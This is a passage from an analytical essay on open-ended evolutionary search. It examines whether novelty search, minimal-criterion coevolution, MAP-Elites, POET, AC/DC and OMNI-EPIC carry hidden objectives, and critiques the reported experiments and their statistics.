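Bowman and Grindrod's test in an unlimited plane suggests a milder conclusion. Their archive kept growing, but more and more slowly, because randomly chosen parents increasingly came from the interior, where their children landed near stored points. Choosing parents from the most recent additions sped up the growth, but restricting the choice too much made the archive drift sideways and leave holes. The slowdown therefore came from how they picked parents, not from the archive reaching a goal.

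### Distances between genotypes and between behaviors

Wiegand measured the distance between genotypes, the numbers that make up each candidate, whereas novelty search normally compares behaviors. He says this difference is unimportant if the only question is whether an objective exists. That is fair for the net argument, which holds for any distance measure. But the choice does affect whether a real search gets close to a net, because a small mutation may change behavior a great deal or not at all.

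Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, constructed a case in which behaviors can lie only on a flat spiral of 15 turns. They measured novelty either in a straight line or along the spiral, and used an encoding whose mutations either push outward or have no such bias. Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when it combined distance along the spiral with unbiased mutations. The other three combinations neglected the interior.

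They then gave the search an archive while keeping the straight-line distance and the outward bias. With no limit on the archive's size, the search covered the spiral. The population first moved outward, then turned back toward the center as the outer turns filled up, and kept swinging in and out by smaller and smaller amounts. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 points were too small to bring it back, and the search succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000. This supports Wiegand's view that the archive provides the pressure to cover the space. But the pressure can fail when the archive is small, and someone using novelty search on a robot usually cannot see the shape of the space to tell which parts are missing.

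### Uniform sampling, and what happens once the space is full

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) describe the same process in *Novelty search* without reference to nets. They argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random search in behavior space, which draws behaviors at random with every part of the space equally likely. A program cannot sample behaviors directly because it can only choose genotypes, such as the weights of a network, and the relationship between weights and behavior is complicated.

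Suppose the model held exactly and the area around a maze's exit made up 1 percent of the floor. Each draw would miss that area with probability 0.99, so 300 draws would all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The same is true of any other area of that size, so the search doesn't favor any part of the floor. The model also fits the poor results Lehman and Stanley got after removing the outer walls, since the exit's share of an endless floor is vanishingly small.

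Uniform draws leave clumps and gaps that a net does not have. Both descriptions can hold if the search visits points uniformly at random and the archive keeps a net of them.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that selection still favors some kinds of candidate after the search has visited every region, although we might expect this to stop if the search ends up sampling evenly. By evolvability they mean how much of the reachable space an individual's mutated offspring cover, and how evenly. They used a small mathematical problem, the hard maze and a simulated two-jointed arm that pushes a ball. For the maze and the arm, they divided the space of outcomes into 2,500 squares and generated 5,000 extra offspring per individual, purely for measurement.

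Evolvability rose under novelty search and stayed high over 1,000 generations. It was lower and less steady under both selection for a goal and random selection. A fourth method rewarded individuals for landing outside the region already explored, or near its boundary. Evolvability under this method fell once the population reached the edges of the space, because the method then favored individuals whose offspring stayed at the edge.

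Novelty search sends the population back to parts of behavior space it has not visited recently. The survivors are individuals that landed far from their parents, which tends to favor lineages that can move a long way in one mutation. Doncieux and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting the search with a random population and freezing the set of behaviors used to compute novelty. Evolvability dropped at the restart and stayed low, but it recovered quickly in a control run where the set kept changing.

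"Inevitable" is too strong, because Doncieux and colleagues cite earlier studies in which novelty search produced less evolvability than fitness-based search did, on a two-legged walker and in mazes with narrow corridors. They suspect that in such fragile tasks most mutants fall or crash, so few can move from one novel area to another. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) describes a related problem. Some individuals have offspring that behave very differently from them but much like one another, such as a robot that gets through a gap while nearly all its mutants hit the same wall. Gašperov and Đurasević suspect that novelty search tends to select such individuals and that these individuals act like local optima, since little variety can come from them.

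### Whether "cover this space" is an objective

Judged by the four questions, the archive as a whole looks more like an ordinary objective than any single novelty score does. The experimenter fixes the space, the distance and the threshold before the run. A bounded space has an end state, a full archive, although many different archives would count as full. At any point in the run, an archive with a cover of 2 is better spread than one with a cover of 3. Once the archive is full, nothing more can enter it.

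For individual candidates, the answer to the ranking question is still no. The algorithm doesn't compare archives with one another either. It picks candidates by novelty, and the most novel candidate is not always the one that improves the cover most. Suppose the archive holds 0 and 3. A candidate at 10 has a novelty score of 7 and would bring the cover down to 3.5. A candidate at 8 scores only 5 but would bring it down to 2.5. Novelty search picks the candidate at 10. The process tends toward covering the space, but Wiegand overstates his case when he calls this the "true goal" of the search, at least if a goal is what an algorithm maximizes at each step.

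Novelty search's tendency to cover the space gives the search a direction that drift does not. Random selection lacks this tendency, and in the experiments by Doncieux and colleagues, it produced individuals whose offspring stayed in a small part of the space. This difference answers a possible objection from defenders of novelty search, that calling the tendency an "objective" makes the word too broad, since a program that prints every whole number would then have the objective of covering the whole numbers.

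The goal of covering the space still gives no direction toward the exit or any other place, which leaves Lehman and Stanley's claim about deception intact. But their argument that invention stops once a search meets its fixed goal also applies to novelty search, because in a closed maze with a fixed list of measurements, a search can finish covering the space. After that, the population keeps moving and its evolvability may stay high, but the robots return to places where earlier robots have already stopped. The search can keep finding new behaviors only if the space grows or someone changes what the program measures.

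## Survival thresholds and archive rules

Novelty search still ranks its candidates, even though the order changes as the archive grows. A minimal criterion replaces the ranking with a pass-or-fail condition for reproducing. A candidate that easily meets the condition gets no more offspring than one that barely meets it.

Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search in 2010 as a repair for cases like the maze without outer walls, where novelty search gets lost. A robot must pass a basic test, such as staying inside the maze, before the program considers it for breeding. The program then ranks the passing robots by novelty. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes the test as a way to keep the population in the interesting part of the search space. Someone has to know beforehand which part that is,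 since a rule against leaving the maze, for example, helps only if the exit is inside it.

### Mazes and solvers that qualify each other

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) also dropped the novelty score. Their program evolves a population of mazes together with a population of neural networks that steer through them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population. A maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it.

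Suppose there are two mazes, an easy one and a harder one. Network A solves only the easy maze and network B solves both. Both networks pass, and B gains nothing from solving the second maze. Mutation then produces two new mazes. B can solve one of them, so that maze joins the population. Neither network can solve the other, so the program deletes it.

In a single run, this procedure produced many different maze layouts and successful routes. The mazes grew more complex and the networks kept solving them, even though the program used no behavior characterization or novelty archive.

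*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why the growth was held back. Once a network solves a maze, nothing pushes its descendants to solve it better. Nothing pushes the mazes to become harder either, so complexity can rise only through drift, the accumulation of random changes. The program also deletes every maze that the current networks cannot solve, even if one of them could learn to with a little practice. The POET system keeps such tasks when they look learnable.

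Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, imagine running the maze experiment for a billion years with enough computing power. They think we might return to find mazes the size of the solar system and robots able to solve them, but they doubt this would count as open-endedness in the most ambitious sense. Such a run would never finish, yet it would produce only mazes and maze solvers.

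### Four conditions, and a world without the criterion

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, made the minimal criterion part of a general hypothesis. They proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet, and left it open whether the four are sufficient:

- Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must be nontrivial. This keeps the population from degenerating into trivial behavior. The first individual must meet it too, or evolution ends immediately.
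- New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees made it possible for giraffes to evolve.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. Otherwise a designer would have to foresee opportunities that don't exist yet. Stanley later relaxed this condition, allowing that a system might instead let every individual interact with all the others.
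- The potential size and complexity of individuals must be unbounded in principle.

Soros and Stanley left fitness off the list on purpose, because ranking individuals against one another risks discarding stepping stones.

Chromaria is a simulated world used to test the conditions. Its creatures are small colored shapes, each with a neural network that reads the colors of the ground and steers. A creature has to move away from its birthplace and plant itself where the ground resembles its own coloring. If it succeeds, it joins a queue of parents and eventually gets a turn to reproduce. Its body stays where it planted and becomes ground for later creatures to match, so each creature that plants itself can create new places for others to plant.

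The 2014 experiment kept the criterion but made the creatures unable to sense one another, which blocked the creation of new opportunities. Over 50,000 reproductions, the creatures in these worlds never spread beyond the places available at the start. In the normal worlds, the creatures' paths varied 2.5 to 3.4 times as much, measured by the variance of their positions.

In 2016, Soros and colleagues removed the criterion. They ran Chromaria 50 times for 350,000 reproductions, with three levels of strictness and a control in which every creature had an offspring whatever it did. They measured variety by sorting the creatures into 216 color types.

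| Required color match | Color types reached, of 216 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 51 | The world barely changed |
| 87.5 percent | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75 percent | 216 | The widest range of behavior, and less order |
| No criterion | 216 | Chaos at first, then planting died out and the world froze |

Every control run ended in stagnation. The creatures lost the ability even to try to plant, and crashing into walls became common. Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. But the control removed all selection, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that mutation wears away the ability to plant when no selection preserves it. Another kind of selection might have preserved it, since novelty search produced competent walkers without a minimal criterion.

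The color test is also less strict than its percentages make it seem. For each of eight colors, the program compares the color's share of the creature's body with its share of the ground, then adds up the eight differences. The 2014 paper treats a total of 1 as a 12.5 percent mismatch, since 1 is an eighth of 8. But the body's shares add up to 1, as do the ground's, so the total can never exceed 2. A creature that is 60 percent magenta and 40 percent blue, on ground that is 60 percent magenta and 40 percent white, scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and passes the 87.5 percent test. If the 2016 experiment kept this scale, its 75 percent test allowed a total of 2 and could reject, at most, creatures that had no color in common with the ground. In that case, the requirement to move away and try to plant was mostly what kept those worlds alive.

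The number of color types also doesn't distinguish the liveliest worlds from the dead ones, since both reached all 216. Soros and colleagues separated them by planting success and observation.

### Whether a threshold is a fitness function with two values

A critic can rewrite any minimal criterion as an equivalent fitness function that scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The Chromaria results give this view some support. Soros and colleagues found that a stricter criterion acts like stronger selection pressure in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and makes the population converge.

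However, a two-valued score guides search much less than an objective like f does. The first creature in Chromaria has to pass, so it already has the highest possible score. An algorithm that only maximized that score could stop there, and later changes in the world do not come from climbing toward a higher one. The kind of deception that trapped the maze robots cannot occur either, because if two robots both pass, the one 20 units from the exit has no advantage over the one 90 units away.

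A survival threshold creates some gradient, because differences in reliability compound over generations. Suppose two lines start with equal numbers, and all creatures that pass have equally many offspring. If 90 percent of one line's descendants and 50 percent of the other's pass in each generation, the first line outnumbers the second by 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, after five generations, even though the program never compares them. In the Chromaria runs with a criterion, the rate of successful planting roughly doubled. Soros and Stanley accept the general point when they call fitness in nature a by-product of the minimal criterion. The gradient favors lines that keep passing, but it need not favor any particular way of passing.

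A threshold can also eliminate stepping stones. A fitness score eliminates those that do worse than their rivals, but a threshold eliminates any that fall below it, even if they have no rivals. Soros and colleagues observe that if reproduction on Earth had required more than a single cell can do, the building blocks of later life would have been lost. The maze that no current network can solve is a small example of the same problem.

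The stronger reply for coevolution is that the set of candidates that pass keeps changing. A mostly green creature fails while the ground in Chromaria is magenta, blue and white, but it can pass later if partly green creatures have planted there. Likewise, a maze that the program deletes early in a run would qualify later if better networks had evolved. The set can change even when the threshold is a fixed number. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), simulated agents reproduce if they keep their energy above a set level for long enough, and how hard that is depends on how much food the other agents leave. An ordinary two-valued fitness function always gives a candidate the same value, so the critic's translation leaves out these changes, which matter most here. The reply does not work for minimal criteria novelty search, because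 a robot that leaves the maze fails in every generation.

This answers the strong charge better than the middle one. Different candidates may pass, but the rule for passing stays the same, and it can steer a run further than its designers expect. Soros and Stanley found that mostly black creatures repeatedly formed a ring around the center of their magenta worlds, although no creature was mostly black at the start, and they ask why this ring seems inevitable. Nobody had made the ring a target, but the starting creature and the planting rule were evidently enough to produce it.

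### One champion per cell

Quality-diversity methods openly bring back ranking. The best known is MAP-Elites, short for multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites. The designer chooses a few dimensions of behavior, divides each into intervals to make a grid, and defines a quality score. The program then repeatedly picks a stored candidate, mutates it, tests the result, and finds the grid cell that matches its behavior. If the cell is empty, the program stores the new candidate there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the new and stored candidates has the higher quality score.

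Suppose the candidates are two-legged walkers, the dimensions are step length and posture, and the quality score is the distance covered. Partway through a run, the grid might look like this:

| Posture | Short steps | Medium steps | Long steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouched | 2.4 m | 3.6 m | 4.8 m |
| Upright | 1.1 m | 3.2 m | empty |

An upright walker with long steps that falls after 0.6 meters now enters the archive because its cell is empty. A crouched walker with short steps that covers 1.9 meters does not, because its cell already holds a walker that covers 2.4 meters. The quality score is used only to compare walkers in the same cell.

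Fixed dimensions can make the program discard new behavior. For example, an upright walker with medium steps might cover 3.0 meters by swinging its arms in a way that no earlier walker has tried. The program discards it because its cell already holds a walker that covers 3.2 meters and the grid has no dimension for arm movement. If arm swinging would have led to running, the search has lost a stepping stone. A designer could add a third dimension with three intervals, increasing the grid from 6 cells to 18, but would first have to realize that arm movement might matter.

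MAP-Elites therefore has a fixed objective in each cell. Every candidate assigned to a cell competes by the same score throughout the run, and the archive in this example can never hold more than six walkers. The search differs from six separate hill climbs because a child can land in a different cell from its parent. A crouched walker's child may stand upright and fill the empty cell, and its descendants may later take over others. Wang and colleagues describe how this worked in the Innovation Engine, a system that evolves pictures. For each category of object, it keeps the picture that an image-recognition network assigns to that category most confidently. The ancestors of a good picture in one category often included pictures from categories that seemed unrelated.

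The stepping-stone argument still holds in a system full of objectives, as long as candidates can move between them. Designers of quality-diversity methods openly use a quality score because they want good solutions as well as varied ones. In one project that Stanley and colleagues describe, a robot used its stored repertoire of gaits to adapt quickly after damage. These methods' fixed list of dimensions is harder to reconcile with a search that never ends, and Stanley and colleagues concede that novelty search and quality-diversity methods are "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days of launching."

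### Language models and tasks under two filters

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities), a system that combines minimal criteria, coevolution and a quality-diversity archive. It evolves a population of language models alongside a population of tasks for them to solve.

The run starts from at least three models that were trained further in different ways from the same base model. To make a new model, the program takes the difference between each parent's weights and the base model's, mixes the differences from two parents and adds the result to the base. It can also add random noise to some components of the weights. A larger "scientist" model supplies the tasks. If most of the population solves a task, the scientist writes a harder variant, if few do, an easier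 one, and otherwise a new variation. Brant and Stanley's mazes, by contrast, could become harder only by drift.

Each population has its own minimal criterion. A judge model reads each new language model's answers to three random tasks, and the program discards any model that produces gibberish. In the task population, the program removes any task that no model in the model population can solve and restores the task's parent in its place.

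Passing the gibberish filter doesn't guarantee a model a place in the archive. The program describes each model by a skill vector, a string of ones and zeros that records which tasks the model solved. The program always keeps the best performer and ranks every other model by its average distance to the nearest models that outperform it.

Suppose model A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 of four, B solves tasks 1 and 2, and C solves only task 4. Each model's score is the number of tasks on which it differs from the nearest better model. B scores 1 because it differs from A on one task. C scores 3 because it differs from B on three tasks and from A on four. If there is room for two models, A and C stay. B is removed, although it solves twice as many tasks as C, because A already solves everything B does. This rule has no grid, but it still needs a measure of performance and a list of tasks that defines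 what counts as different.

Dai and colleagues selected teams of three or eight evolved models using only AC/DC's own tasks, then tested them on public benchmarks. They mainly measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the team answers correctly. Averaged over four model families, the teams of eight beat a single much larger model from the same family by 10.19 percent and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 2.99 percent. But the teams had eight tries at each question, and the larger models had one. A fairer comparison is with one ordinary model prompted eight times, which the teams beat by 2.04 percent. Most of that advantage comes from the DeepSeek family, and the average across the other three is about 0.4 percent.

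Coverage is also useful only if someone can recognize the right answer among the eight. When the team had to give a single answer, its average advantage over the repeatedly prompted model fell to 1.05 percent, and it trailed GPT-4o by 7.17 percent. The evidence for the evolutionary process itself is stronger. Teams of eight did 3.62 percent better when the tasks evolved along with the models than when the tasks stayed fixed, and 7.02 percent better than when Dai and colleagues switched off all the evolutionary components.

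Removing only AC/DC's gibberish filter lowered coverage for teams of three by 2.46 percent, and removing only its ranking by distance from better models lowered it by 2.39 percent. Neither the filter nor the ranking alone explains the results, so a critic looking for AC/DC's hidden objective has to examine both. The gibberish filter is a fixed test, although a model applies it. The impossible-task filter changes with the population, since a task that no model can solve in one generation may be solvable in a later one. The ranking also changes, because each model's rank depends on the other models and the current tasks.

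Other parts stay fixed, including the scientist model that writes all the tasks. Dai and colleagues say using one model for this limits what the system can explore. The evolved models mostly recombine what the starting models already knew. Human experts reviewed 47 generated tasks and rated 69 percent as unlike standard benchmarks but only 38 percent as creative.

AC/DC's limit on answer length also acted as a selection rule. During evolution, AC/DC cut off every answer at 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so models that gave short answers solved more tasks and were more likely to survive. The benchmark tests allowed 1,024 tokens, and many of the comparison models exceeded that limit, so brevity helped the evolved models there too. Dai and colleagues present this brevity as an advantage. The limit made the search favor short answers however the tasks or the population changed, even though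 it was not part of either minimal criterion.

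## Encodings and environment generators

A selection rule can only choose among the candidates that the encoding lets a search produce, so a hidden objective could also be in the encoding. Some systems also have an environment generator, which makes new tasks or worlds for the agents, and these tasks have their own format.

### Expressing a candidate and reaching it

Suppose a program describes an obstacle course by five numbers: the roughness of the ground, the narrowest and widest gap, and the lowest and highest stump. If each number can take ten values, the program can make at most 10⁵, or 100,000, terrains, however long it runs. None of them will have a patch of ice, because none of the five numbers describes ice.

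Allowing each number to take more values does not help much. With 120 values each, the format allows about 25 billion terrains, but all of them are still made of gaps, stumps and rough ground. Removing the upper limits makes the count infinite, but the program could then keep widening gaps forever.

A format also affects which of its terrains the search is likely to find. Mutation makes small changes, and each intermediate terrain has to survive selection. If the widest gap starts at 0.8 and grows by 0.4 per mutation, reaching 6.0 takes 13 increases. If no walker can yet cross a gap of 4.0, the lineage may die out before reaching 6.0, even though the format can represent a gap that wide.

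### POET step by step

These five numbers, and these step sizes for the gap, come from the main experiments with POET, which evolves terrains together with neural networks that steer a simulated two-legged walker across them. (The full format adds the height and number of stairs, and a random seed that settles where the obstacles fall.) Each terrain has its own agent. The first pair is flat ground and a network with random weights, and the program then repeats these steps:

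1. It trains every agent on its own terrain by testing 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifting the weights toward the better ones. This method is called evolution strategies. The reward is the same everywhere: points for moving forward, small deductions for tilting and for motor effort, and a loss of 100 for falling.
2. At intervals, it lets terrains reproduce if their agents score at least 200. A score of 230 on a completed course counts as solving it.
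3. It makes up to 512 mutated terrains and gives each a copy of its parent's agent.
4. It discards any new terrain on which that copy scores below 50 or above 300, a minimal criterion that removes what is too hard or too easy.
5. It ranks the rest by novelty, scored as in novelty search but on the terrains' numbers, with k set to 5.
6. It tries the other agents on each new terrain, checks the 50-to-300 window again, and admits terrains up to a cap. The oldest pairs leave when the population is full.
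7. At other intervals, it tests every agent on every other terrain, both as it is and after one step of training. If a visitor beats the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The range of courses that can be admitted changes with the agents. In one run, a walker that shuffled along on its knees scored 309 on flat ground, so another flat course would have been too easy to admit.

That walker also shows why transfer matters. Its flat terrain produced a child terrain with small stumps, where a copy of the kneeling agent kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the standing agent transferred back to the parent terrain and replaced the kneeling one. With the same amount of training, it reached a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling agent for 3,000 iterations without transfer, it never stood up.

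The paper describes step 6 inconsistently. Its account of the algorithm gives priority to the most novel terrains, but its account of the experiment says that when too many terrains pass, those with the lowest scores enter first. The second rule would push steadily toward difficulty, so the discrepancy matters to anyone looking for a hidden objective.

### Training directly on POET's terrains

To check that the terrains were hard, Wang and colleagues took several that POET had made and solved, and trained new networks on them from scratch with the same method. On three terrains with a single kind of obstacle, the best of five attempts scored 39.6 on rough ground, 17.9 on gaps and 13.6 on stumps. The walkers learned to move forward and then stand still before a serious obstacle, since falling loses 100 points and waiting loses almost none. The reward for walking was deceptive here, as distance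 to the exit was in the maze.

The POET experiments also included a gentler curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles toward the chosen terrain. It received as much training as POET had spent on that terrain and its ancestors. Terrains were graded by how many of three thresholds they met: a stump height of at least 2.4, a gap width of at least 6.0 and a roughness of at least 4.5. The curriculum often reached terrains that met one threshold, but it fell well short of those that met two or three.

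The comparison favors POET in one respect, because every target was a terrain POET had already solved. If someone had picked a terrain beforehand, POET might never have reached a similar one, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it would. The evidence for stepping stones is stronger, because POET solved no terrain that met all three difficulty thresholds when they switched off transfers.

### A looser format and a different measure of novelty

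POET used the same numbers to specify terrains for the simulator and to measure how different two terrains were. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses and replaced the numbers in both.

A small neural network builds the landscape by taking each horizontal position and returning the height of the ground there. Mutation can add nodes to the network, so in theory it can produce any ground profile at any resolution. But it returns only one height for each position, so it can't produce tunnels or overhangs, and nothing in the landscape can move.

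The intricate landscapes would also take many mutations to reach. Each mutation adds a node with probability 0.1 and deletes one with probability 0.075, so the networks grow by about one node every 40 mutations unless selection favors larger ones. The program makes new terrains every 150 iterations, so a line of descent in a run of 60,000 iterations can include at most 400 mutations. Chance alone would add about ten nodes over that many mutations.

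For novelty, they compare terrains by how the agents rank on them. The program runs all current and archived agents on a terrain, clips very high and very low scores, and converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Here is an invented example with three agents:

| Terrain | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Ranks as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle hills | 250 | 180 | 90 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
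| Shallow dips | 220 | 150 | 60 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60 | 140 | 210 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The hills and the dips look different, but the distance between them is 0 because they rank the agents in the same order. The stumps reverse that order and are at distance √2, or about 1.41, from both. This measure needs no list of terrain features, so it avoids the problem of hand-made behavior characterizations. But what counts as new depends on which agents exist. If a terrain requires a skill that no agent has begun to learn, all the agents tie for the lowest score.

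On the old five-number format, the new measure led to the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made one, but took 82.4 percent more computation. Wang and colleagues consider the extra computation acceptable because the hand-made measure had been built for that format.

The Enhanced POET paper measures progress by counting the terrains that fell inside the admission window for the agents produced so far in the run, including archived ones, and that the system eventually solved. It calls this count ANNECS, for accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. Over five runs each, the original POET's count flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000, only slightly more slowly than at the start. The paper attributes the slowdown to harder terrains needing longer training.

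This comparison changes the format, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, so it cannot separate their effects. Wang and colleagues credit mainly the format, which is plausible because the new measure alone did no better than the old one on the old format. They also expect the longer curve to flatten eventually, once there is no new terrain left that the walker's body can cross. They attribute this limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". That is true of the loop, but the loop cannot make anything until someone supplies a format, a body and a reward.

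### AdA and 25 billion tasks

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also expect POET to plateau once its agents can solve all possible terrains. Their other example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA improved over repeated tries about as quickly as human players did on 30 hand-written tasks held out of its training.

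AdA's training drew on 25 billion task variants, which combine different world layouts with different games, and prioritized those that offered the most to learn. Even so, Hughes and colleagues estimate that the novelty of its abilities began to level off after about one month, though they infer this from the published results and have not run the training for longer. They think that with ten times the computation, AdA would almost certainly stop producing anything new to a human observer.

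Five settings with 120 values each would give about 25 billion variants. That count doesn't show how many variants require a skill that the others do not, which is what matters. Hughes and colleagues also attribute AdA's limits to the size of its neural network. A better task generator would therefore not have been enough, because the agent has to be able to retain what the new tasks teach.

### Environments written as code

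POET's terrains vary, but its agents always earn their reward by walking to the right. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by having a language model write each environment and its reward as a Python program. Two tasks can then use the same ball and moving target, one that rewards hitting the target and one that penalizes touching it.

The program keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned and tasks they have failed. It picks an archived task at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and asks the language model for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. The model describes the task in words and then writes the code, with up to five attempts to fix errors. In a further step, a language model compares the new task with its nearest neighbors in the archive and discards it if it seems dull. This use of language models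 as judges comes from an earlier system called OMNI. An agent then trains on the task, starting from the network that learned the most similar one, and separate generated code checks whether it has succeeded. If the agent fails, the model revises the environment and the agent tries again, up to a limit.

In a run of 200 iterations that started from three tasks, the model wrote tasks about kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, although nothing in the starting tasks moved by itself. The run also produced clusters of near-copies. In several tasks, the robot had to fetch an object and bring it back, whether outdoors, through connected rooms or between two levels, with time limits of three or five minutes. A search over code can still settle into variations of the same task, even though code can express almost anything.

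This long run involved no learning, because Faldor and colleagues assumed that the agents would solve every task. They trained agents only in five shorter runs. In the one they describe most fully, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the program rejected one more as uninteresting. Later tasks built on earlier ones. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both. When an agent could not push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. Leaving out what agents fail at keeps tasks learnable, but an early weakness can then prevent the search from following a direction that a better agent might have followed.

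Faldor and colleagues report that OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the judgments of interest. The evidence for this is weak because each method had only three runs. Even if all three OMNI-EPIC runs beat all three runs of a control, chance would produce that ordering one time in 20. For the runs with training, they counted solved tasks, as POET's developers had, but included only those that a language model judged interesting. That count favors a system that uses such a model to filter its tasks over a control without the filter.

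Three things still bound the system:

- **The simulator.** All the code runs in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with a robot that can only drive, turn and jump. Faldor and colleagues admit that OMNI-EPIC therefore cannot yet generate every possible learning environment, an ability they call Darwin Completeness. Python can express any computation, so they suggest letting the model modify simulators or write new ones.
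- **The language model.** It proposes what its training has made likely. Faldor and colleagues cannot rule out that some environments resemble ones in the training data, though they searched online and found no matches. They hope that a growing archive will lead the model beyond what people have written, but they did not test this.
- **The compute.** Training an agent on every task was too expensive for a long run, so nobody knows from these experiments whether the tasks would stay both new and learnable after thousands of rounds.

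Allowing arbitrary code would remove the simulator's limits on what the format can express, but it would not extend what the search can reach. Nearly all possible programs are useless as environments, and the language model determines which tiny fraction of programs the search visits.

### Whether a program can outgrow its design

Moving platforms were new compared with OMNI-EPIC's starting tasks, but PyBullet could simulate them from the start. Whether they depart from the design depends on how we describe it, and two papers on artificial life base their classifications of novelty on this point.

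Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, start from an observer's model of a system, a description of the kinds of things in it and how they relate. Behind the model is a meta-model, the stock of concepts from which the observer builds it. They distinguish variation, innovation and emergence according to how much of this description a new thing upsets. Taylor, in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, adopts the same division and renames the kinds exploratory, expansive and transformational. Applied to POET's terrains, it looks like this:

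| Kind of novelty | What the observer has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variation, or exploratory novelty | Nothing | A gap of 6.4 where the widest was 6.0 |
| Innovation, or expansive novelty | The model | A new type of obstacle |
| Emergence, or transformational novelty | The meta-model | Something that is not terrain at all, such as a rival walker |

The original POET produces only variation, since someone has to edit the program before it can make a new type of obstacle. Banzhaf and colleagues would not call this open-ended. Taylor would if the space were so vast that no process could visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. POET falls far short of that condition, since it encodes each environment in five numbers and plateaued after 20,000 iterations.

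A computer with finite memory has finitely many states, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually repeat one and cannot keep producing new states forever. Banzhaf and colleagues conjecture a similar limit for all finite discrete systems. They also argue that adding levels of organization soon exhausts the supply of basic parts. If ten parts make one whole, ten such wholes make a larger one, and so on, then a single thing at the ninth level uses a billion basic parts.

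The argument about memory is correct but matters little in practice. One kilobyte already has 2⁸¹⁹², or roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶, states, and no computer will ever run through them. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore ask whether a system is effectively open-ended, with enough room left for further innovations. Taylor's objection to fixed programs is more useful. Designers usually hard-code how candidates develop, how the program evaluates them and how they reproduce. They can also hard-code ways for these rules to change, but then the rules can change only in those ways. If the candidates carry out these processes themselves, the processes can evolve too. In Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, a mutation can alter the instructions that do the copying.

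Taylor also suggests that extra possibilities can come from outside, for example from the internet, or from parts with more properties than the designer had in mind. He cites a physical circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved to oscillate. It passed their test by working as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers. The search found a solution outside its designers' idea of a circuit without breaking any rule, because real components respond to radio waves whether or not anyone plans for it. Simulated parts have only the properties that someone programmed.

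So a fixed program can produce things its designer did not describe, but only within its own rules. Tierra's basic instructions stay the same while the copying routines change, and Python stays the same whatever OMNI-EPIC writes in it. A large space of possibilities is not sufficient either. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report that the field's most significant challenge is to achieve a higher order of complexity growth in systems whose complexity can already scale indefinitely.

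### Boundaries and targets

An encoding limits which candidates a search can produce, but that limit is not an objective, because it doesn't make some candidates count as better than others. Banzhaf and colleagues draw a related distinction, noting that "open-ended" can mean either that a process does not stop or that it has no specific objective.

One way to tell a boundary from a target is to change the part in question and see whether the order of the existing candidates changes. If Wang and colleagues had raised POET's maximum gap from 10 to 20, the program would have scored two terrains with gaps of 3 and 5 the same. If they had rewarded standing still instead of walking, the order of the agents would have reversed. POET's format is therefore a boundary, and its reward is a target that was fixed before the run and is identical on every terrain. On the four questions, the format is fixed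 and limits what the search can produce, but it specifies no end state and ranks nothing. OMNI-EPIC also has a boundary, but it has many targets, which the language model writes during the run.

Reach is harder to classify. If 99 of every 100 mutations led to stumps, most terrains would have stumps, much as if a score had favored them. But a score for stumps would eliminate a rare terrain without them, whereas POET would admit it on the same terms as the others, and perhaps ahead of them because it is novel.

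A boundary can nevertheless act like an end state if something steadily pushes the search toward it. If POET admits the lowest-scoring terrains first, the obstacles will tend to grow until they reach the format's maximum values or the limits of the walker's body, and anyone who knows those limits can roughly predict where the run will end. Ranking by novelty pushes the search toward those limits less directly, since a terrain with a small gap in an untried combination of obstacles can rank above one with a wide gap in a familiar combination.

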